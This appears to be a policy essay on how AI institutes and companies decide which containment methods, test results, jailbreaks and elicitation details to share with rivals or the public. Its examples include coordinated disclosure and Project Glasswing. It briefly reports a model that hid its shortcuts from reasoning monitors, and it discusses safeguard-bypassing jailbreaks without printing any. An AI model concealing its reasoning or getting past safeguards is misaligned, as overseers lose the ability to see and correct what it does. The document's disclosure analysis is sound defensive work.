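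Monitoring has some value even when everyone knows about it, because the chance of being caught discourages people. Employees who know that their company logs every download may take fewer risks, or they may look for a way to avoid the log. AI models could react either way too. In a training run described in Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, a penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, and the model left a larger share of its shortcuts unmentioned.

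Countries could work together on testing monitors without exchanging the monitors. Bucknall and colleagues think that such tests carry less risk than joint tests of the models, partly because they are less likely to advance a rival's strategic capabilities. A common method for measuring how often monitors fail is safe to publish, but a list of the cases that one company's monitor missed should be withheld at least until the company has fixed them.

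OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns different measures to each stage of a model's life: isolation during research, close monitoring when employees use the model, and safeguards against misuse after release. The need for secrecy therefore grows as a model nears public release, so a government that wants to start sharing containment methods with other countries will find it easiest to begin with those used during research.

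### A common standard for protecting weights

Bucknall and colleagues propose that countries develop common standards for protecting model weights while each organisation keeps its own security measures confidential. The joint work could include encryption protocols suited to very large models, specifications for secure hardware, and ways for an outsider to check that protection is adequate without seeing the weights. They cite the International Organization for Standardization as a precedent, since countries used it to agree on requirements for encryption equipment and then built their own equipment. Participants would have to keep the discussion general enough that nobody revealed a weakness in an existing system.

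The proposal can now build on existing work. In a 2024 report, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for model weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that RAND tied the third and fourth levels to existing American government standards. Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft for the fifth and highest level in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Security at that level should withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and state support.

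The draft puts the weights in enclaves, small protected networks that each occupy a single building and sit inside a larger network with no outside connections. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one isn't enough to expose the data. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop a theft even if every other defense fails. The intelligence agencies this design is meant to keep out can read all of these details, and Thiergart and colleagues evidently expect it to work anyway.

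The published draft also includes doubts, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a hostile state. The whole field has these problems, so naming them doesn't expose a particular site. But they limit what other countries can borrow. The draft relies on American government standards for computer systems and secure rooms, and some of its requirements approximate powers only a government has. A laboratory in Nairobi or Shanghai could follow the network plan fairly closely but would need its own arrangements for vetting.

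Laboratories have few real thefts to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. It describes security as uneven across companies, some of which had made no public commitments, and warns that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. This is a reason to share the standard early, since a laboratory that receives it after finishing its data centre may have to rebuild.

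A private site is harder for other countries to trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that monitoring every use of a model may require keeping its weights in a few places, with security that another party can confirm. Inspectors who checked that security might learn about the arrangements that Bucknall and colleagues would keep confidential.

### The nuclear locks

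Rivals have shared a containment technique before. In the early 1960s, the United States described permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons, to the Soviet Union. These locks follow Kerckhoffs's principle closely, because an officer who knows how they work still can't fire the weapon without the code.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. The administration wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. American officials shared the basic idea, partly through a public speech in December 1962 by John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel. They didn't need to supply hardware, because Soviet engineers could design a lock to fit their own weapons.

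The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), compares this case with later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding's explanation is based on the complexity of the technology. A simple safety device can be shared as an idea, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts pass on by working together. The country giving help then has to get close to the other side's weapons programme without revealing its own secrets, which requires trust between the specialists.

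In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories trusted each other enough to exchange visits and work together for years on protecting warheads and nuclear material. They could help each other with complicated systems because they had learned what they could discuss and what they had to leave out.

American and Chinese laboratories began similar exchanges in the 1990s, but their relationship was newer and less extensive. China was interested in the locks, but the United States did not share them. By then the advanced versions were deep inside the weapon, so explaining them fully could have revealed something about the warhead. The exchanges broke down at the end of the decade amid American accusations of nuclear espionage.

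After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan with training and physical security but didn't provide the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. American officials worried that sharing them might break the law and reveal too much, while Pakistani officials feared that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Even a country that wants a safety device may refuse one it can't inspect, which is a good reason to share AI containment techniques as open designs rather than finished products.

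By Ding's reasoning, a cap on outgoing data or a two-person rule should spread easily, because a competent engineer needs only the idea. Secure chips and well-tuned misuse filters are more like the later locks, because they take practical experience and explaining them fully may reveal how a company's chips or models work. The comparison is limited, because a government that shares an idea can't be sure its rival will use it, and a company has less reason to pay for a filter that protects strangers than a country has to keep control of its own warheads.

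Drawing on the precedent, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that risk management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical help, which might also advance Chinese AI. It adds that early contact between specialists can make later cooperation possible. Such contact is fragile. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

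### Would sharing help a rival deploy faster?

A safer system is also easier to use, so a government that shares containment techniques may help its rival release powerful models sooner. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the risks of cooperation. The nuclear locks similarly made it easier for Washington to keep its weapons on allied territory, where members of Congress had worried about who really controlled them.

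Evidence from AI supports the objection too. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protection, and released it with the new filters in place. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its accident and resumed most of its testing once it had improved its controls. OpenAI's account of its new environment ends with the restart of frontier training. In each case, containment helped allow the work to go ahead. Song and colleagues argue that some safety advances give hardly any competitive edge, but also that trustworthy AI helps people adopt the technology with confidence. These claims can both be true of the same measure if it speeds up all companies without favouring any of them.

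Other measures slow their users down. The enclave design may make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, and code needs testing and approval before it can run near the weights. Filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. A rival that adopted all the measures would face the same drawbacks.

Whether sharing reduces risk depends mostly on what the rival would do without help. Suppose it plans to release a model in 12 months with weak safeguards, leaving a 4% chance of a serious accident per year of use. With shared techniques, it releases the model after 6 months, but the yearly risk falls to 1%. Over two years, the total risk is about 4% without sharing (one year of use) and about 1.5% with sharing (a year and a half of use). Sharing would raise the total only if the better safeguards still left a yearly risk above roughly 2.7%.

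But if the rival would otherwise have held the model back, sharing the technique raises the risk over the two years from zero to 1.5%, because it removes the only thing that was delaying the release. Few Chinese developers seem to be in that position. SemiAnalysis found no published safety results for most of their models, which suggests that missing safeguards seldom stop a release, though some companies may have run tests without publishing them.

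The calculation also omits the rival's gain in money and influence, which a government may care about more than a small change in accident risk. Helping a rival protect its model weights has another drawback, because securing them against thieves also secures them against the helper's spies. An intelligence agency might oppose sharing for that reason alone, even if it kept the models away from criminals.

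## Which details raise attack capability enough to withhold?

Sound containment designs mostly keep working after an adversary has read them, but some findings from AI tests become dangerous as soon as someone who would misuse them has them. Thurnherr has proposed a way for friendly institutes to judge such information before sharing it. Bucknall and colleagues have also proposed a way to judge it, but they consider rivals such as the United States and China.

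### Thurnherr's two questions

For any information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it might include a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the British and American institutes should share the information with the international network. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it for now, though they might still show it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

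| Default | Information |
|---|---|
| Share | Lessons about running an institute, research plans, standards for evaluation and risk management, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, risk estimates and capability forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, test results for models already on the market |
| Withhold | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights and other trade secrets |

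Most of the information Thurnherr would share by default is about how to organise testing. Someone who stole an institute's research plan or its definition of an incident would be no better at attacking anything.

Some information has to be judged case by case because it can help both defenders and attackers. A forecast that future models will make some attack much easier lets a foreign government prepare, but it may also give a criminal a reason to seek unauthorised access to those models. Even a plain test result can lead a rival to a line of research that it hadn't thought promising.

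Thurnherr would withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents because they could show a thief how to reach a company's models, but would consider sharing less detailed versions. Anthropic's redacted account of its testing accidents in July 2026 is an example of a less detailed report.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and need splitting. "Detailed evaluation methods", for instance, could cover both the number of attempts a model gets and a prompt that defeats its safeguards. An institute that withholds a detail should also record whether it is protecting a company or the public, because a cheaper way to train models may be a valuable trade secret without helping anyone attack a hospital.

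### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of cooperation on four risks: the work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival's AI more than one's own, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared code.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
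|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they record what all parties already know. Drafting one doesn't require access to another party's model, and drafters can avoid subjects that touch on national security. The remaining risk is mostly political, since governments and companies sometimes promote standards that favour their own interests.

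Evaluations are harder to share because a good test contains expert knowledge. To test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the test writers have to know which steps are difficult, and their questions reveal some of that knowledge. A government that wanted a dangerous model could also use the test score as a target. If rivals run the test together, one may need access to the other's model. Tests for false or biased content avoid most of these problems.

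Infrastructure rates worse than evaluation software alone would, because the category also includes shared computing clusters, which a partner could use for harmful work.

Bucknall and colleagues give no rating worse than moderate, and they don't tell rivals to avoid evaluations. Their ratings are judgements about whole fields of work, so they aren't enough to decide whether to publish a particular prompt.

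### When publication favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It helps most those in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Within a publication, an original insight helps experts who narrowly missed it, while working code helps people who could not have written it themselves.

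For defenders, the main questions are whether a fix exists and whether it can reach everyone who needs it. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the repair automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. The problem is worse still in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

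Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is more like the locks than like software. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

By the same reasoning, institutes can be more open about hacking tests than about biological ones. A hacking test usually relies on software flaws that people can fix, whereas a biological test may involve a disease that has no vaccine. This reason for openness would weaken if AI systems learned to exploit flaws faster than people could install fixes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, calls the balance between attack and defence unsettled for such systems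 and finds no public benchmark that measures it for fully autonomous work.

### Six questions about a detail

An institute can apply these arguments to a particular detail by first asking how much uplift it gives over what is already public. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. If four of the five steps in an attack are in textbooks, the fifth deserves far more protection than the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask what rule they want the whole field to follow, and they reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that a rival group will soon publish the missing piece anyway.

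Specificity also matters, because the commands for combining several small flaws help an attacker more than a warning that models can combine them. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for hacking. Of these, 39% released the code and another 11% printed the attack prompts, while 7% withheld the code or limited access to it for security reasons. Most of the remaining papers didn't mention availability. Anyone who obtains such an agent can aim it at a new target, and it may become more dangerous whenever the underlying model improves.

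The institute also has to consider who could use the detail. A foreign intelligence service may be able to work it out alone, while most amateurs couldn't follow it even with instructions. AI is changing what amateurs can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can let people with limited training in biology perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. Technical language and the need for unwritten know-how therefore protect a document less than they used to. An institute that published something because only specialists could apply it may have to judge similar documents differently in future.

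A working fix can remove the reason to withhold a detail once people install it. Developers can often change a safeguard for every user of a closed model at once, but they can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

A less detailed version may serve defenders just as well. The study of novices in biology reported its overall results but left out instructions that someone could follow. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), on how people can influence which sources AI search tools cite, published its measurements but withheld its content templates. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly advises people who find a flaw in the software that screens orders for custom DNA to demonstrate it while taking as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard.

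Finally, an institute can always publish a withheld detail later, but nobody can take a detail back once it has spread. Lewis and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. But waiting also does permanent harm if a hospital is attacked before it receives a warning that would have helped.

### A worked example

Suppose criminals will attempt an attack 50 times. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success does 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 50 × 0.02 × 10 = 10 units. If an institute publishes a detail that raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises to 15 units, so publishing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5 units of harm in other ways.

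Now suppose a fix cuts the chance of success to 1% for targets that install it. After publication, 80% of the possible targets install it, and the others face the full 3%. The average chance of success is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%, and the expected harm is 7 units. Publication now leaves people safer than if nobody had learned of the problem. This holds as long as more than half of the targets install the fix.

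The institute could also announce the fix without explaining the attack, in which case unprotected targets would still face only a 2% chance.

| What the institute does | Targets with the fix | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, no fix exists | 0% | 2% | 10 |
| Publishes the detail, no fix exists | 0% | 3% | 15 |
| Publishes the detail and the fix | 80% | 1.4% | 7 |
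| Announces the fix without the detail | 80% | 1.2% | 6 |
| Announces the fix without the detail | 50% | 1.5% | 7.5 |

A vaguer announcement is better if it persuades as many people to act as a detailed one would. If people ignore it because they can't see how serious the problem is, publishing the detail may protect more of them.

The timing of publication also matters. Suppose 10 of the 50 attempts will happen before the fix is ready. If the institute publishes the detail immediately, those 10 have a 3% chance of success, the other 40 have a 1.4% chance, and the total harm is 8.6 units. If it waits for the fix, the total is 7.6 units.

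The example holds the number of attempts fixed, but publication may attract new criminals. If publishing the detail raised the number of attempts from 50 to 75 and the chance of success to 3%, and no fix existed, expected harm would rise from 10 to 22.5 units. An institute will rarely know any of these numbers precisely, but it can still ask which of them would change its decision. Often that will be the share of people who install the fix.

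### Why elicitation is the hard case

Deciding whether to withhold elicitation methods is difficult because they make a test more accurate by making the model better at the dangerous task. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Evaluators found the technique valuable, and developers built it into the standing instructions of some models. No rule could have let evaluators use it while keeping it from everyone else who wanted a more capable model.

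Whether a fix exists depends on the method. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak if somebody reports it. Happe and Cito found that in 17% of the papers in their sample, researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of these papers mentioned telling the company that ran the model. If the method is extra training on an open-weight model, nobody can block it. If the method is to give the model more time, there is no flaw to fix.

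Publishing a vaguer version of a finding also works less well than usual. If an institute announces that a model succeeded in four of ten attacks after careful prompting but keeps the prompts secret, an institute abroad may test the next model without those prompts, see one success in ten, and wrongly conclude that the new model is safer.

Song and colleagues argue that a country or company may want to warn others about a system that poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for drawing more dangerous behaviour out of a system could be too sensitive to share. Without those methods, the country that gets the warning may be unable to check it or to run the same test on its own models.

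Institutes could reduce this problem by publishing how much difference elicitation made. A statement such as "Careful prompting raised success from one in ten to four in ten" would show other testers that an untuned result may be far too low, but it would not reveal the method. Institutes could also publish techniques that are already widely known and give the exact prompts only to institutes that will run the test. It will be hardest to decide whether to publish new methods that work on many models, because testers need those most and they stay useful to attackers longest.

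### The hacking test, layer by layer

The answers to the same questions differ across the seven layers of the hypothetical hacking test, in which a model fetched a secret file in four of ten attempts.

| Layer | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Publish | Similar programs are already public, and it contains no attack |
| Written protocol | Publish, including the token budget | It gives attackers little, and nobody can interpret the score without it |
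| Task design | Publish an outline | Skilled intruders know the usual steps, but a new one needs a separate decision |
| Test items | Give to institutes that will run the test | A description of how the testers built them is enough for most others |
| Elicitation settings | Publish known techniques and the size of their effect, and give exact settings to trusted testers | They may work on real targets, and often no fix exists |
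| Transcripts | Give to the developer and trusted institutes, and publish redacted extracts | They show every step of a successful attack |
| Summary result | Publish | Defenders can act on it, and attackers could learn much the same by trying the model |

Some of these decisions depend on the test. If the simulated network contains an unpatched flaw in real software, the test items should go first to the company that can patch it. If every flaw is old and has a patch, attackers gain little from the items, and the main reason to restrict them is to keep them out of training data. The case for publishing the summary also assumes that people can already use the model. Before release, outsiders can't try it themselves, so the result would tell them something new.

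An institute should withhold more details about a biological test, because even an outline of the task could point to a dangerous experiment, and defenders might have no quick way to protect people.

### When one institute decides for everyone

Careful institutes may still publish too much if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people can each release the same information, and each wants to do so only if it benefits everyone. They all estimate the benefit honestly, but some estimates are too high. The information gets out if even one person overestimates the benefit enough, so the most optimistic person decides for the group.

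If the true value of publication, V, is negative, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly publishes is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(−V) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make publication look worthwhile. In an example from the paper, V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16% chance of making the mistake. With four people, the chance that somebody makes it is about 50%. For the ten members of the institutes' network, the formula gives 82%.

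Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If publication has a value of +1 and each of the ten members has a veto, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. If they decide by majority vote instead, the chance that six or more make the same mistake is about 1 in 500. Real institutes use similar software and guidance, so their errors will often coincide, and a majority vote will be less reliable than this.

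Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their reasoning before acting, although this may be impossible if the information itself is dangerous. They also suggest that the larger the group, the larger the expected benefit someone should require before acting if they have to decide alone. In one version of their model, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the value at above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1.

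Following the law is another remedy, but it works poorly across borders. If each country follows its own law, the country most optimistic about publication is the most likely to allow it, and readers everywhere can then see what is published. An agreement between British and American institutes to withhold a jailbreak would achieve very little if an institute elsewhere published it. Countries would need a common procedure, such as a vote among the institutes that have the same finding.

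Such a procedure might silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an internet forum, argues that acting alone is usually beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include the people the decision affects. In AI testing, an employee who acts alone also has a safer option than full publication, which is to reveal that a company is hiding a dangerous result without releasing the prompts that produced it.

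### How the United States regulates hazardous biology

Biologists have argued about dangerous publications for much longer than AI researchers have. In May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace the American policy on risky biological research within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The existing policy had been due to take effect the next day. The government released the replacement almost fifteen months later, on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

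The new rules mostly apply before an experiment begins. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that are likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a disease spread more easily and making it resistant to treatment. If an experiment might produce one of them, the researchers' institution weighs the risks and benefits, and then an independent national body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

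The policy leaves publication largely to journals. Researchers describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. An information hazard can count as a harm to society under the policy, but purely computational work isn't prohibited unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. Researchers may therefore use AI to design a new form of a disease, but they need to follow the policy to make it in a laboratory.

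AI institutes could decide which layers of a test to restrict before running it, when nobody yet knows whether the result will be alarming or embarrassing. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can publicise the information it is meant to hide. At a conference in 2011, a Dutch virologist presented work on making bird flu contagious between mammals. An American advisory board did not recommend against publishing the papers until after the conference.

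Other features of the policy would work badly for AI. The policy relies on federal funding and physical laboratories, but someone who downloads a model can test it at home. It also bars federal funding for any life-science research that involves institutions in countries of concern. A similar rule for AI could stop American institutes from working on protocols with China, although Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks of that work as minimal.

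Caution also leaves governments less certain how much AI adds to the danger from weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons may violate security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

### The case against withholding

Secrecy can hide mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. For that reason, the journal let them withhold its genetic sequence. The restriction limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less unusual than first reported, and their tests of existing antitoxins contradicted the original result. AI tests can contain similar mistakes. The safety institutes found one in their first joint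 exercise by exchanging code and logs.

An institute can reduce this danger by showing the full details to a few outside experts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes several levels of disclosure to outside evaluators and suggests that companies redact sensitive details that aren't central to a result. A few experts will still miss things that a whole field would catch, so public access matters more when a result is surprising, especially if governments are about to act on it.

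Attackers may also already know what an institute is trying to hide. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that partial secrecy was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. Someone who can rebuild a model from a paper might never have thought of it themselves. Among defenders, a large technology company may also already know about the problem and gain little from publication.

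The objection that attackers already have these capabilities is stronger for general findings than for tools. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* points out that people can already buy services for influencing AI search results, so manipulators would learn little from its measurements. But releasing the study's templates would have given people free access to something they now have to buy or develop.

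Companies can also cite safety when their reasons for withholding details are commercial. A company that won't publish how often its filter fails may be protecting the public or avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum case that calls it unethical to impede competing researchers for commercial reasons. Thurnherr's test partly allows such reasons, since answering yes to its question about proprietary information is enough to justify withholding a detail.

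*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes making each restriction a public decision that others can challenge. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would have to approve it. A public log would record what kinds of material were withheld, who approved the restriction and when the committee would reconsider it. Critics could object to the restriction itself, the choice of reviewers or the restriction's continuation past its review date. Because critics could not see the material, the log's trustworthiness would depend on the reviewers who sign it.

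## How are sensitive details disclosed in practice?

Someone who keeps a dangerous detail from the public usually still has to tell the few people who can act on it. Software security has a routine for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it, then publishes it on an agreed timetable. AI companies now follow this routine when their models find flaws in other people's software, and parts of it also suit flaws in the models themselves.

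### From private report to publication

Suppose an AI company's model finds a serious flaw in a free program that hospitals use to book appointments. The program's maintainers are volunteers who look after its code. The table shows what would happen under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which applies to reports sent from January 2027.

| Time | Step |
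|---|---|
| Day 0 | The company privately sends the maintainers a report that a human researcher has checked, with a suggested repair if it has one |
| Day 15 | If the maintainers haven't answered, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator |
| Day 30 | The company publishes the flaw even if nobody has fixed it, though maintainers who are making progress may get 14 more days |
| 30 days after a fix | The company publishes the full technical details |

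Less serious flaws have a deadline of 45 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days, and the maintainers can get seven more.

The private report keeps criminals from learning about the flaw while the hospitals are defenceless. Without the deadline, maintainers could put off the repair indefinitely, and the hospitals would go on trusting an unsafe program. The wait after the repair gives the hospitals time to install it before anyone publishes instructions an attacker could follow.

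### When the flaw is in a model

Suppose a researcher discovers a jailbreak that works on models from five companies. If the researcher tells only one, its repair may give attackers a hint about what to try on the other four. But if the researcher tells all five, the least careful company may leak the jailbreak, and the others have to wait for the slowest. Ordinary software has a similar problem when the same mistake occurs in many programs, and Anthropic aims to warn all the maintainers before such a finding becomes public. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a similar process for flaws in models, through which developers would tell each other about significant risks and the remedies they had found.

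It is also hard to tell when a company has fixed a jailbreak. A new filter may block the researcher's exact prompt but miss a reworded one. Even with ordinary software, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, often exchanged several messages with a company before both agreed that a flaw was fixed. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team will still track repairs but will no longer let them affect the publication date. Applied to jailbreaks, that rule would sometimes mean publishing a prompt that still works. It would be safer to publish the type of weakness and how well the repair performed, and to keep the prompt private for as long as it works on a widely used model.

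Open-weight models are the worst case because their developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. A private warning still helps businesses that run the model for customers, since they can add their own filters, but a criminal can run a copy without one. Setting a disclosure deadline can't get those copies fixed, so there is little reason to publish the full method once the businesses have been warned.

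People outside the companies find some of these flaws. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites Longpre and colleagues (2025), who say that outside reviewers bring expertise and methods that can expose problems a company has overlooked. It also warns that evaluators who can retrain a model or examine its filters may learn how to get past those filters. An evaluator and a company should therefore agree before the test on who will receive such a finding and when it may be published.

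### An exchange among six companies

The Frontier Model Forum has built a private channel for findings of this kind. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all its member companies signed in March 2025. It covers three types of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and tampered training data
- threats to models, such as the people who try to steal or manipulate them and the methods they use
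- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. In principle, this restriction keeps shared elicitation methods out of commercial products, but it is probably hard to enforce because an engineer who learns a useful technique will still know it after moving to another project.

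The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test sets for prompts about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. The forum reported in May that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no examples or figures, so outsiders can't judge how large they were.

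The exchange is a club good, meaning that its benefits are limited to members. The six members don't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company, so a jailbreak that members have learned to block may still work on other companies' models. The forum wants to try sharing with other leading AI companies. As of May it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments, so a safety institute can't rely on it for information.

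Legal worries also limit what companies exchange. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed bill that would help keep the law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. The Frontier Model Forum says its own arrangements comply with competition law. It also expects that companies would share less with it if reporting a near miss to it obliged them to file an official incident report.

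### Who decides what to black out

A company that publishes a safety report can leave out the sensitive parts and tell readers what is missing and why, as Anthropic did in its account of its testing accidents. Readers have less reason to suspect a cover-up if the company decides what to remove before it sees the results.

A company could make that decision in its safety framework, the document that explains how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what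 companies have written down, and some may do better in practice.

Many of the frameworks rely on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues object that this wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to check later whether it kept its commitments. A redaction rule worded this way would have the same problem. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it isn't clear what counts as a violation, and a promise to redact "as appropriate" would be very hard to violate.

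A useful rule would list the kinds of detail the company withholds, such as working jailbreaks and unrepaired flaws, and require the published report to mark every omission. The company should also publish a record of changes to the rule, because without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company revised the rule sensibly or backed away from it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without a clear justification.

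### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it judged that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It offered the model first to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

About 50 organisations took part in Project Glasswing at the start, including launch partners such as Microsoft and Cisco and over 40 others. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would join, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic also ran a separate programme that let vetted security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards against misuse. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports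 that by October Anthropic had merged the two programmes into three tiers of access.

Outside testers of AI models often get much less access. *Expanding External Access* proposes three levels, from asking the model questions to examining and retraining it. It notes that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview for months, partly because they were working on their own software and had an obvious reason to keep its flaws secret.

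Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the project's first weeks, gave totals and a few examples but withheld most details until users had installed the repairs. The project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. The report doesn't give the number they had fixed, but Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

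Outsiders can follow Anthropic's own search for flaws in open-source programs in more detail. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list where each flaw first appears only as a code computed from its hidden description. It withholds the affected program's name and the type of flaw until the disclosure deadline has passed. Anyone can then check that the published description matches the code. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early totals as of November in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

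| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

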